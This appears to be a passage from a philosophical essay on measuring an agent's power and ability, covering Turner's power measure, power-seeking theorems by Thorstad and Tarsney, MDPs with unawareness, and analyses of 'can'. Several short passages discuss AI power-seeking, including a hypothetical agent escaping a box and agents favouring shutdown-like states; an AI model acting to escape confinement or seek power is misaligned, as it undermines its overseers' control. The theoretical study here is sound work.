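where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

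In an example from Turner, an agent chooses between eating candy, eating a chocolate bar and hugging a friend, then stays in the chosen state forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward, M, and receive M at every later step. V − R(s) is therefore γM + γ²M + γ³M + …, which equals γM/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives M. The highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's power is 3/4 with three states to choose from and would be 1/2 with only one.

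This calculation includes the best policy even if the agent would never think of it. In a short talk, TurnTrout gave a counterexample to his own measure in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier looking at you. For almost any goal, the best policy would start with these twitches and then pursue the goal, so your power by this measure is still quite high, even though you have hardly any in the ordinary sense.

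The counterexample works even if no such twitches exist. On the podcast AXRP, Turner pointed out that buying the ticket with the right number is a policy that wins the lottery. It would still be wrong to say that you have the power to win.

### Replacing the goal instead of the action

Turner's repair is to measure how well *this* agent would achieve many different goals. We treat the agent as an algorithm that takes a goal and everything it has observed, and returns a policy. We then average how well its policies do across the goals. A person facing the soldiers might plead or run, but he would not produce the right twitches for any of the goals, so his power is low.

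Turner and colleagues define this version formally in an appendix. They write pol(R, γ) for the policy the agent would follow, informally the best one it knows about, and calculate the average from this policy instead of the optimal one. We can picture their example as two rooms with exits. At each point, the number of actions available to the agent is a one followed by ten billion zeros. Half lead to the left-hand room and half to the right-hand room. In the left-hand room, half the actions lead to exit 1 and half to exit 2. In the right-hand room, one action leads to exit 3, one to exit 4, and all the others to exit 5.

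An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn how to reach exits 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never find the way to exit 3 or 4. If the exits have random rewards between 0 and 1 and only the final exit matters, the agent's power at the start depends on what it has learned.

| What the agent knows | Exits it can reach on purpose | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the actions | None | 1/2 |
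| Everything except the two rare actions | 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 |
| Everything | All five | 5/6 |

The two measures rank the rooms in opposite order for an agent that hasn't found the rare actions. By the original measure, the agent has more power in the right-hand room (3/4) than in the left-hand room (2/3), because the right-hand room has three exits and the left-hand room has two. By the repaired measure, it has more power in the left-hand room (2/3) than in the right-hand room (1/2), because it knows how to choose between two exits in the left-hand room but knows how to reach only one in the right-hand room.

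The measures also differ for the lock. Suppose the lock ends up either open or shut, each result has a random reward between 0 and 1, and nothing else matters. By the original measure, the woman's power is 2/3 however many digits the lock has, because some number opens it. By the repaired measure, her power is 1/2 + p/6, where p is her chance of opening the lock in time. She gets 1/2 on average by leaving the lock shut, and being certain to open it whenever she wanted to would add 1/6. For the three-digit lock, her power is 0.525 if she has ten minutes and 0.65 if she has an hour. For the ten-digit lock, it is almost exactly 0.5 in either case. The repaired measure, unlike the original, therefore reflects the degrees of ability in the table of locks.

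McCarthy and Hayes determined what an automaton can do by disconnecting its output and considering every signal that could be sent in its place. This includes signals the automaton could not find itself, so Turner instead changes the agent's goal and lets its own algorithm work out the signals. He suggests that power is then meaningful even in a universe where everyone has only one course of action, because we can still ask what a person's algorithm would do with a different goal.

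But some agents have no obvious place to insert a different goal. At the talk, Daniel Filan gave the example of a program trained to play an Atari game. It may have a goal somewhere in its network, but nobody can easily replace that goal with another. Turner answered that dividing an agent into a goal and an algorithm can be a useful abstraction even when it isn't literally true of a person. He agreed that Filan's objection would be a real worry for anyone who wanted to calculate the power of an actual agent in this way.

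### Which policies an agent can find

The repaired measure is only as clear as the idea of a policy that the agent can find. At the talk, Ben Pace asked Turner how to tell which policies a human or a particular AI system can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm only a limited history of observations or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet.

A time limit helps with the lock because we know how the woman searches, but it helps less with Hex. Suppose a player has an hour to think about her first move. She could consider the winning move and its consequences first, so in one sense she could find it. But if we count every train of thought a person could have, we also have to count the one in which Maisy thinks of 448-961-5237 and decides to dial it. Findable actions would then be the same as physically possible ones.

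To avoid this, we have to hold fixed how the agent searches, as well as how long. This gives a definite answer, but perhaps one that is too strict. If the player would have overlooked the winning move only because she happened to start on the left of the board, it seems harsh to say she was unable to find it. We could let such accidental details vary and ask how often she would find the move. Findability would then come in degrees, as with the lock, but we would still have to decide which details are accidental. We should probably count her starting point as accidental, but not her lack of talent for the game.

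The original measure also makes it hard to explain why an agent would want to think harder or get a better computer. On AXRP, Filan brought up the example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. We would expect it to want many computers, but the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, and an agent that already had this policy would not need computers to calculate them. Turner replied that optimality isn't the whole problem, because the usual models also leave out an agent's thinking about its own thinking. Under the repaired measure, better thinking does at least increase power, because a better algorithm finds better policies.

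### Weighing goals and future power

Another questioner, habryka, pointed out that averaging over goals requires deciding how much weight each one gets. If we chose only strange goals that reward being unable to do anything, an agent would do best by shutting itself off. TurnTrout replied that in a system with finitely many states, we can treat all the states alike, for example by giving each an independent random reward from the same distribution.

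This is a reasonable choice when we know nothing about the goals, but it makes the result depend on how we count states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of connected states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad uses the example against their conclusions about what artificial agents will do, but it also casts doubt on the measure as an account of ability, because having many slightly different ways to count sheep hardly makes an agent powerful.

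Treating all outcomes alike isn't enough to rank every pair of situations either. Tarsney (2025) proves this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by comparing two kinds of influence. In a version with four possible outcomes, the first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (worth 0) and the other three perfect (worth 1) prefers the first situation, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common. When an agent has one definite goal, as Maisy does, we can avoid this difficulty by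 considering only that goal.

Rob Miles asked Turner whether an agent locked in a box gains power by getting out, or already has that power once it has thought of a good escape plan. Turner called this "the big issue" with thinking of power in terms of optimal value. If an agent has consistent beliefs and already expects its plan to work, it won't expect to become more powerful by carrying the plan out. But if escape is too hard for it, or it thinks so, and somebody unexpectedly lets it out, its power increases only then.

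As with enabling actions, it helps to specify a deadline. An agent that can escape on Thursday is able, on Monday, to be outside by Friday but not by Tuesday. The discount rate γ plays a similar role in Turner's formula. With a low γ, rewards outside the box hardly count while the agent is still working on its escape, so it has less power inside the box than it would with a high γ.

### Two recent accounts of power

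Two accounts from 2025 and 2026 don't adopt Turner's repair. Thorstad restates the original measure, which uses the best possible policy. His three objections are about what the theorems imply for the behaviour of artificial agents, and none is that the agent might fail to find that policy.

Tarsney defines power by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent could bring about by following some strategy. In the simplest version, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. All possible strategies count, however hard they are to find. In one of his examples, friends ordering a pizza together are all so meek that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. By his definition, this is true even if none of them realises how meek the others are, so his notion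 of power is close to Schwarz's effective ability.

His framework can handle Maisy's ignorance, though, if we treat the combination as random, so that each number she might dial has a one in ten billion chance of opening the safe. She then can't bring about any lottery in which the safe is likely to open. Hex is harder to handle because which moves win isn't a matter of chance. If the framework includes the whole game as its rules define it, winning for certain is one of the first player's lotteries. We could add probabilities for the player's uncertainty about the moves, but these would describe her limited ability to calculate, and the framework gives us no way to work them out.

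Both accounts can reasonably leave out the agent's search, because Tarsney and Thorstad are interested in what very capable agents would do. The best policy may be a fair approximation of their behavior, but it is a poor approximation of what a person would do when trying to open a safe or win a game of Hex.

### Discovering actions by exploring

The agents discussed so far know what their basic actions are. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) considers Markov decision processes (MDPs) in which the agent is unaware of some of its actions. For example, someone playing a video game for the first time may know only about the arrow keys. A mathematician looking for a proof could in principle write down any English text, but only a few of these texts prove the theorem.

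An agent who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything, like the hotel guest who has never thought of pressing 9, will choose among the actions she knows. Halpern and colleagues study an agent who realises that there may be others, and give her an extra action called *explore*, which she can always take and which sometimes makes her aware of a new action. Exploring has its own reward, which may be lower if she finds nothing, because thinking about a chess move takes time even when no good idea comes.

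The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the probability that the agent's t-th attempt to explore succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all her earlier attempts failed. How it changes with t depends on the kind of search. If she is feeling for the power button on a new phone, it goes up because fewer places are left to try. If she is testing random actions, it stays the same. If she is looking for a proof, it may go down because every failure makes her more doubtful that a proof exists.

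Halpern and colleagues ask when such an agent can learn to act *nearly optimally*. This means that, for any margin of error and any probability of failure above zero, she eventually gets an average reward within that margin of the best possible, with at most that probability of failing. The best possible reward is roughly what she would get from the best policy that can use any of the actions, including the ones she didn't know about at first.

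Suppose that she knows one action and is missing a single better one. She even knows how good the missing action is, but not what it is. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², her chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that she has still found nothing after t attempts is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)).

The probability that the agent misses the better action is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and about 0.505 after a hundred. It stays above 1/2 however long she explores, so she can't learn to act nearly optimally.

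If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability that she has found nothing after t attempts is 1/(t + 1). It is 1% after 99 attempts and approaches zero as she keeps trying. Halpern and colleagues prove that whether she can learn to act well depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If the sum is infinite, she can learn to act nearly optimally. If it is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are situations in which no method of learning will get her close to the best reward.

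How fast the sum grows determines how long she needs. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, she can learn in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, she needs exponential time. Cutting the probability of failure to 1% might then take roughly e¹⁰⁰ attempts, a 44-digit number.

Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns to act nearly optimally whenever this is possible. It explores each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities is large enough to make a missed action unlikely. The algorithm can run without knowing how many actions there are, but it needs the discovery probabilities, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the agent's own subjective estimates. An agent who overestimates her chances of discovery will stop exploring too early and may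 never find a better action.

The theory is intended partly for robots. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 joints and other independent ways of moving, so its designers can program a few movements by hand, such as walking on level ground, but not movements for every kind of terrain. As *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) points out, the number of possible actions is typically enormous, and only a few are useful. If the designers can estimate the discovery probabilities, they can work out whether to let the robot explore or to program the movement by hand.

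Someone who can learn to act nearly optimally may not be able to do so in time. Suppose Maisy explores by dialling random numbers. Her discovery probability is one in ten billion on every attempt, so the sum of these probabilities grows without bound, in proportion to the number of attempts, which is faster than the theorem requires. She can therefore learn to open the safe in polynomial time. But at four seconds a try, she would need about 3,800 years to have a 95% chance of finding the combination.

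## Achieving the goal through the action rather than by luck

A player who needs a six throws a fair die and gets one. Another player wants a red card and draws one from a shuffled pack lying face down. Each takes a physically possible action that achieves her goal, and each knows how to throw or draw. But neither could guarantee the result beforehand or repeat it on request.

In the 1970s, Anthony Kenny used cases like these to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility. The ordinary logic of possibility contains two principles, which we can call *Success* and *Distribution*. In the formulas, ◇ means "it is possible that" and ∨ means "or".

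- *Success:* A → ◇A. Whatever happens is possible. If ability were a kind of possibility, anyone who does something would be able to do it.
- *Distribution:* ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B). If it is possible that A or B happens, then A is possible or B is possible. If ability were a kind of possibility, anyone able to do "A or B" would be able to do A or able to do B.

The die is a counterexample to Success, because the player rolled a six but isn't able to roll sixes. Kenny's own example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. The pack of cards is a counterexample to Distribution. The player can always supply a card that is red or black, but if someone asks for a red card, she can only hope to draw one, and the same goes for a black card.

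Giving up Success is fairly easy. It holds only if the actual world is always among the possible worlds we consider, and logicians have weaker systems without this assumption. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Distribution holds even in the weakest standard system. Suppose "possible" means "true in at least one of the worlds we consider", and in one of them the player draws a red or black card. The card in that world is either red or black, so there is either a world in which she draws a red card or a world in which she draws a black one.

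Mark Brown solves this by considering sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Each action open to the player has a set of worlds that could result from it, and she is able to achieve a goal if she achieves it in every world in at least one of these sets. Drawing a card has 52 possible results. All of them are red or black, but only 26 are red and 26 are black, so Distribution fails, as Kenny said it should. Brown's condition is the guarantee of success that the logics of planning require. It is too strict for most everyday skills, since even an excellent darts player sometimes misses, so later versions require only that the player succeed reliably enough.

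### Leaving accidents out of the count

Schwarz still looks for a single world in which the agent succeeds, but he excludes worlds in which she succeeds by accident. In some worlds the player draws a red card, but only by luck, so those worlds don't count, and the same is true of black. Whenever she draws a card, though, she draws a red or black one, and not by luck. So she can draw a red or black card, but she can't draw a red one, nor can she draw a black one. If accidental successes count, both of Kenny's principles hold, and she can draw a red card in the weaker, effective sense.

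Schwarz describes a conversation in which this weaker sense would be natural. Betsy, a beginner at darts who can barely hit the board, is recovering from an accident. Her friends wonder how far she can throw and which points on the wall she could reach. She can't reach anything higher than three metres, but she can reach points below two metres unless they are too far to the side. If the bull is in the area she can reach, it is true to say that she can hit it.

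In the stronger, transparent sense, Betsy can't hit the bull. On this account, a hit is accidental because she has no good reason to expect it when she decides to throw, regardless of how often she would hit the bull in other circumstances. Schwarz accepts the surprising consequence that if a time traveller has informed Betsy that her next dart will hit the bull if she throws it, she is able to hit it even in the stronger sense, though she throws as badly as ever. This seems right if we want to know whether she can win tonight's bet, because she could promise a bullseye and keep her promise, but this ability would be a bad reason to put her in the team.

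The sentence "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" sounds wrong even if Maisy opened the safe by luck. This is awkward for Schwarz, because the sentence should then be true in the stronger sense. Schwarz points out that "Maisy was able to open the safe, but she didn't open it" also sounds odd, and that linguists have explanations of why "was able to" tends to suggest that the person did the thing. The oddity may therefore have more to do with the past tense than with luck.

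### Whether "can" has a sense that requires control

Alfred Mele's *Agents' abilities* (2003) distinguishes three levels of ability: the simple ability to do something, the ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability of the kind we associate with promising. Someone throwing a die has only the simple ability to roll a six, because he can't control how the die lands. A basketball player who makes half of his free throws can score intentionally, but he would be rash to promise that he will make the next one.

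Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that ability doesn't require control. He starts from two claims that many people find attractive. One is that being able to do something requires control over it. The other is the principle of Success, which Kenny rejected, that anyone who does something is able to do it. The two claims can't both be true, because people do things they don't control. Mandelkern's new evidence comes from our judgements about how likely it is that someone can do something.

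In a handout on the same topic, Mandelkern describes Susie, who throws darts haphazardly and hits the bull by luck about once in every thousand throws. If ability requires control, the probability that she is able to hit the bull with her next throw should be zero, because we know that she has no control. If Success is true, that probability can't be lower than the probability that she will hit it, which is about one in a thousand. A small probability seems more natural than zero, and Mandelkern concludes that such judgements favour Success.

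Other judgements count against Success. It seems sensible to say of a child with a handful of darts, "Susie can't hit a bullseye, but she might." If Success were true, "she can't" would imply "she won't", so the speaker would be saying that Susie won't hit a bullseye but might.

Schwarz would explain the conflict by the ambiguity of "can". In the blog post *Ability, control, and chance*, he says that people who think luck is not enough may have in mind either *robustness* or *control*. Robustness means succeeding whenever the need arises, in all sorts of circumstances, while control means being able to guarantee success without relying on favourable external circumstances. He holds that only the stronger reading of "can" requires either of them. On this view, we hear the weaker reading in the question about Susie's chances and the stronger one in the remark that she can't but might. Mandelkern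 could reply that if the stronger reading existed, we should also be able to hear the question about her chances in a way that makes the answer plainly zero. Perhaps we can. A father who asks how likely it is that his four-year-old can hit the bull might accept the answer "not likely at all, she's four", and he might also accept "she can't, but she may get lucky".

Even if Mandelkern is right about the word, the die-thrower differs from someone who picks up the die and sets it down with the six on top. Anyone deciding which of them to rely on for a six needs to know about this difference.

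### Succeeding if one tried

The most famous attempt to define ability is the *conditional analysis*:

S is able to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

G. E. Moore defended a version of the conditional analysis of ability in 1912, and David Hume had held something similar in the eighteenth century. The analysis explains why the lucky die-thrower and Maisy lack the relevant abilities. The die-thrower would probably fail if she tried to roll a six, and Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe.

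*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) gives an example that the analysis handles well. In this version, Susie is a small child who speaks English. She can't hit the bullseye, or at least it isn't clearly true that she can. But she can say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening of a philosophical book she has never heard of. Both events are possible and both would be very unusual, so we can't distinguish them by what is possible or normal. We can distinguish them by what would happen if she tried. She would succeed in saying the sentence, but nobody could say that she would hit the bullseye.

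Keith Lehrer's example of the red sweets shows that satisfying the condition is not enough for ability. Somebody offers a bowl of small red sugar balls to a man who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He can't bring himself to touch one. It may still be true that he would take one if he tried, because a world in which he tries is one in which the aversion has lifted. The analysis then wrongly implies that he is able to take one. Mandelkern and colleagues are not completely convinced that he would, since he might recoil even then. They offer another case that avoids this doubt. John declines a dinner invitation from a friend by saying "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie". We can easily understand him as telling the truth, even though he would succeed if he tried to have dinner with his friend.

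Other cases show that someone can have an ability without satisfying the condition. A good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. She was surely able to make it, but it can't be true that she would have made it if she had tried, because she did try. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally.

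A defender can answer that the golfer had the general ability to make putts like this one and lacked only the specific ability to make it at that moment. But the analysis then implies that whenever someone tries to do something and fails, she lacked the specific ability to do it, even if she had the skill, a good putter, a flat green and no wind. Specific ability was supposed to mean that every prerequisite is in place, and they all seem to have been in place for the golfer.

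The analysis also has trouble with statements about what someone can't avoid. "He cannot but go to the basement" means that he isn't able *not* to go there, which by the analysis means that he would go there if he tried not to. Suppose a lift has only two buttons, one for the basement and one for the ground floor, and an electrician has crossed the wires so that each button takes John to the other floor. John doesn't know this. If he tried not to go to the basement, he would press the ground-floor button and end up in the basement. Trying not to go to the ground floor would likewise take him there. So by the analysis he can't avoid either floor, though he will get to only one of them.

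### Some available action that would work

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the idea of trying but let the agent try something other than the goal itself:

S can φ if and only if there is some practically available action A such that S would φ if S tried to do A.

They call this the *act conditional analysis*. The missed shot supports it best. Jones, a skilled golfer, aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust of wind blows his ball off course. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right. Since there was an action that would have worked, he was able to make the shot even though he tried and failed. Milo, a worse golfer, would probably have missed wherever he aimed, so we can't say that he was able to make it. The analysis also handles the man who can't breathe normally by trying to, because he would breathe normally if he tried to write a paper. It handles the crossed wires too,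 because John doesn't end up in the basement whatever he tries.

The analysis distinguishes between kinds of failure. Suppose a basketball star misses a difficult shot. If he missed because he didn't know that a teammate was about to block a defender for him, he was able to make the shot, because something he could have tried would have worked. If he tried the right movement but was too tired to complete it, Mandelkern and colleagues say that he was not able to make that shot, though he can generally make shots of that kind. If his attention slipped, they suggest that he never tried the precise movement needed, and so he was able to make the shot.

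The analysis now depends on which actions are *practically available*. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss an example from Timothy Williamson in which Lizzie has one chance to press the winning button in a grid of a hundred, without knowing which it is. If the seventh button wins and pressing it is available to her, the analysis implies that she can win. But suppose she is in a falling aeroplane, where one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If she didn't know which button to press, it would seem wrong for her to say that she can turn on the autopilot.

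On this account, whether an action is available depends on what we are asking whether the agent can do. As a rule, an action is available if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing that thing or of not doing it, which requires her to know that it is such a way. Pressing the seventh button is therefore available to Lizzie when we ask whether she can press it, but not when we ask whether she can win, because she doesn't know that pressing it would make her win. We can also judge availability by all the facts instead of by what she knows, and then she can win, since she only has to press the seventh button.

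This more generous reading still requires skill. Suppose Susie and an expert called Smith are both playing with darts that are heavier than usual, and neither of them knows it. "Smith is able to hit the bull, he just has to compensate for the weight" is true. The same sentence about Susie isn't clearly true, even though either of them could happen to hit the bull.

On this analysis, Kenny's principle of Distribution holds for a particular draw from the pack. If a player called Leo tried to draw a card, he would draw a red or a black one, so either he can draw a red card or he can draw a black card. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this and add that there may be no fact about *which* he can do. Distribution fails for Leo's general abilities, because he can normally draw a red or black card without normally being able to draw a red one or normally being able to draw a black one.

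The main objection is that the word "available" may make the analysis circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes a red sweet practically available to most people but not to Lehrer's man. If the answer is that most people are *able* to choose one, the analysis uses ability to explain ability. Mandelkern and colleagues admit that what someone can do may influence which actions are available to her. They reply that they want to clarify what "can" means and don't claim to define it in other terms.

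Replacing "available" with "reasonable" is not easy either. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, vary Lehrer's example. Mari has the same phobia, but her therapist has systematically misled her, so as far as she knows, red sweets bother her no more than they bother other people. She could reasonably decide to take one, yet she can't even try. Conversely, someone who is upset or distracted may deliberate unreasonably and still be able to do everything she usually does. If we judge what is reasonable by all the facts instead of by Mari's beliefs, we get the right answer, but only because one of those facts is that she can't try.

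### A high enough share of successes

A missed putt doesn't show that a golfer can't putt, and a lucky bullseye doesn't show that a child can play darts. It is natural to conclude that ability depends on how often someone would succeed, not on what happens in one situation. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, calls this the *success view*. In a simplified form:

S is able to A if and only if S succeeds in a high enough share of the relevant situations in which S intends to A.

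Two darts players, Anna and Ben, are aiming for the bull. In a quiet room, Anna hits it with 70% of her throws and Ben with 40%. Noise distracts Anna, so in a crowded pub she hits it with only 20%, while Ben still hits it with 40%. Whether each of them can hit the bull depends on what success rate we require and which situations we count.

| Situations that count | Anna | Ben | Who can hit the bull if 50% is enough | Who can if 30% is enough |
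|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quiet room | 70% | 40% | Anna | Both |
| The crowded pub | 20% | 40% | Neither | Ben |
| Half of each | 45% | 40% | Neither | Both |

If the threshold is 30%, Anna loses the ability when she moves from the room to the pub, even though her arm and her training haven't changed. The view explains the difference between general and specific ability through the choice of which situations to count. We count a wide range of situations to judge how good she is in general, but only situations like tonight's to decide whether to bet on her tonight. As with the combination lock, the right threshold depends on why we are asking.

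Schwarz uses Usain Bolt to show how much the choice of situations matters. In his prime, Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but at most moments he couldn't have done it then and there, because he had just eaten, was sitting in an aeroplane or was wearing the wrong shoes. If we counted all of those situations, his share of successes would be tiny. We count only those in which he is rested and on a track, apparently because we already know he can do it there. Jaster can reply that the speaker's interests select the situations, as they select the facts that a speaker holds fixed. But the view then depends heavily on that selection. There are also infinitely many possible situations, so "a high enough share" needs some method of weighing them.

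Lehrer's man again raises the question of which situations to count. If we count only those in which he has his phobia, he may never intend to take a red sweet, and then there is no share of successes to calculate. If we also count those in which he has recovered, he succeeds in nearly all the situations in which he intends to take one.

A success rate alone can't distinguish skill from chance. A basketball player who scores with one in six shots from the halfway line is good at something most people can hardly do at all. The die-thrower also gets her six one time in six, so if the threshold is low enough for him to have an ability, she has one too. The card player draws a red card half the time, so she lacks the ability to draw one only if the threshold is above 50%, but then Ben also lacks the ability to hit the bull, even in a quiet room.

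We could allow for this by comparing the success rate with how often the same result occurs when the agent intends something else. If the basketball player aims at a friend in the stands, the ball hardly ever goes through the hoop. When the die-thrower wants a two, she gets a six just as often as when she wants a six. Her intention doesn't affect the result, which seems to be a large part of what we mean by calling it luck.

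Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional analysis to machine-learning models in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they propose that a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried", and they aim to make this precise enough for testing language models. Since reliable success allows for occasional failure, a model can fail once and still have the capability, just as a golfer can miss a putt he is able to make. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring from one wrong answer that a model lacks a capability, because the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success to separate what a model can reliably solve from its lucky guesses. It is less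 clear what counts as trying for a system that may have no intentions.

### Whether any conditional analysis can work

Kearl and Wallace argue that probably none can. Besides the conditional analysis and the version with available actions, they consider the proposal that ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A glass stays fragile inside its packaging, although it wouldn't break there. Similarly, someone can keep a general ability even when something would stop her from using it. But that is not the ability we care about when we ask whether an action is up to her on a particular occasion.

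Kearl and Wallace also consider an analysis that David Lewis sketched in notes published after his death. On this analysis, someone is able to φ if some basic action would amount to φing and there is no *obstacle* to her performing it. An obstacle is something that would prevent her from performing it even if things were slightly different. This handles the red sweets case well, because the phobia would still stop the man if the bowl were blue or the room warmer. Lewis meant it as a new approach, but Kearl and Wallace group it with the other analyses because it still explains ability by what would happen in slightly different circumstances.

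Their argument starts from cases described by Barbara Vetter, in which people act without trying to. A good running back in American football sees a gap in the defence and runs through it before he has tried or decided to do anything. An improvising actor takes up her partner's suggestion just as spontaneously. If these abilities don't involve trying, definitions of ability in terms of trying leave them out.

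One can answer that the running back did try, only not consciously. Kearl and Wallace find this plausible but think it raises another problem. Trying is then something people do all the time without effort or notice, and the analyses assume that they are able to do it. Jones could have made his shot because he could have tried to aim to the right of the tree, but the analysis with available actions doesn't explain what makes it true that he could have *tried* to. Lewis's analysis adds only that nothing robustly prevented him. Roderick Chisholm made the same objection to the original conditional analysis in 1964. Since every version so far has either met counterexamples or assumed some ability that it didn't explain, Kearl and Wallace expect the next one to do so too.

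Kearl and Wallace don't regard this argument as conclusive, and four or five failures are not strong evidence about theories that nobody has thought of yet. The value of an analysis also depends on its purpose. In the debate about free will, the disputed question is whether people can try or choose otherwise, so a theory that assumes they can doesn't help. Someone who wants to know whether Maisy can open the safe, or whether Anna can hit the bull, may assume that they can move their fingers and throw. The conditional theories are then useful because they connect these small abilities to larger goals. Kearl and Wallace allow that semanticists, who study what sentences with "can" mean, may reasonably make the same assumption.

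### Success by the wrong route

All these definitions compare what someone tries or intends with what then happens. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Donald Davidson described a case that shows why a match between the two isn't enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that he could get rid of them by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The climber's want and belief caused the very movement that he knew would bring about the result he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally.

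Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, because the agent's reasons lead to the result by the wrong route. It differs from ordinary luck because it can be reliable. Suppose the climber's nerves are so weak that his hands go slack every time he forms the intention to let go, before he can act on it. He would then drop the other man in every situation in which he intends to, so Jaster's simplified formula would give him a perfect score for the ability to do so. By contrast, a beginner at darts whose one good throw flies exactly as she hoped succeeds by the intended route, but not reliably.

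| | By the intended route | By another route |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably | An expert putts on a flat green | The climber's hands go slack whenever he intends to let go |
| Unreliably | A beginner's dart happens to fly where she aimed | A golfer's ball bounces off a tree and into the hole |

Requiring events to follow the agent's plan excludes the ball that bounces off the tree, but it doesn't clearly exclude the unnerved climber, who planned to loosen his grip before it loosened. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how reasons must cause a movement for it to count as an intentional action. One difference between the unnerved climber and a man who lets go deliberately is that the latter guides his hands while he does it. He could tighten his grip again if the other climber suddenly found a foothold, but the unnerved climber could not. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether "can" requires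 a non-accidental connection between the agent and the result, though they are inclined to think that a speaker who says "he can" merely suggests one.

Some unusual ways of achieving a goal are perfectly good. Schwarz discusses Tallulah, whose left arm is paralysed but whose right arm is healthy. She can't move her left arm in the sense a doctor would ask about, because its muscles don't respond, but she can pick it up with her right hand and move it as she would move a cup. If the goal is to get her left arm off the keyboard, this works as well as any other way, and she fully controls it. The doctor excludes it only because he is asking about the muscles in her left arm.

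The nervous climber could even come to resemble her. If he learned that the thought of letting go always makes his hands go slack, he could call up that thought to drop the rope, for instance when his fingers were too cold to open in the ordinary way. The slackening that used to happen to him would then be part of how he dropped it.
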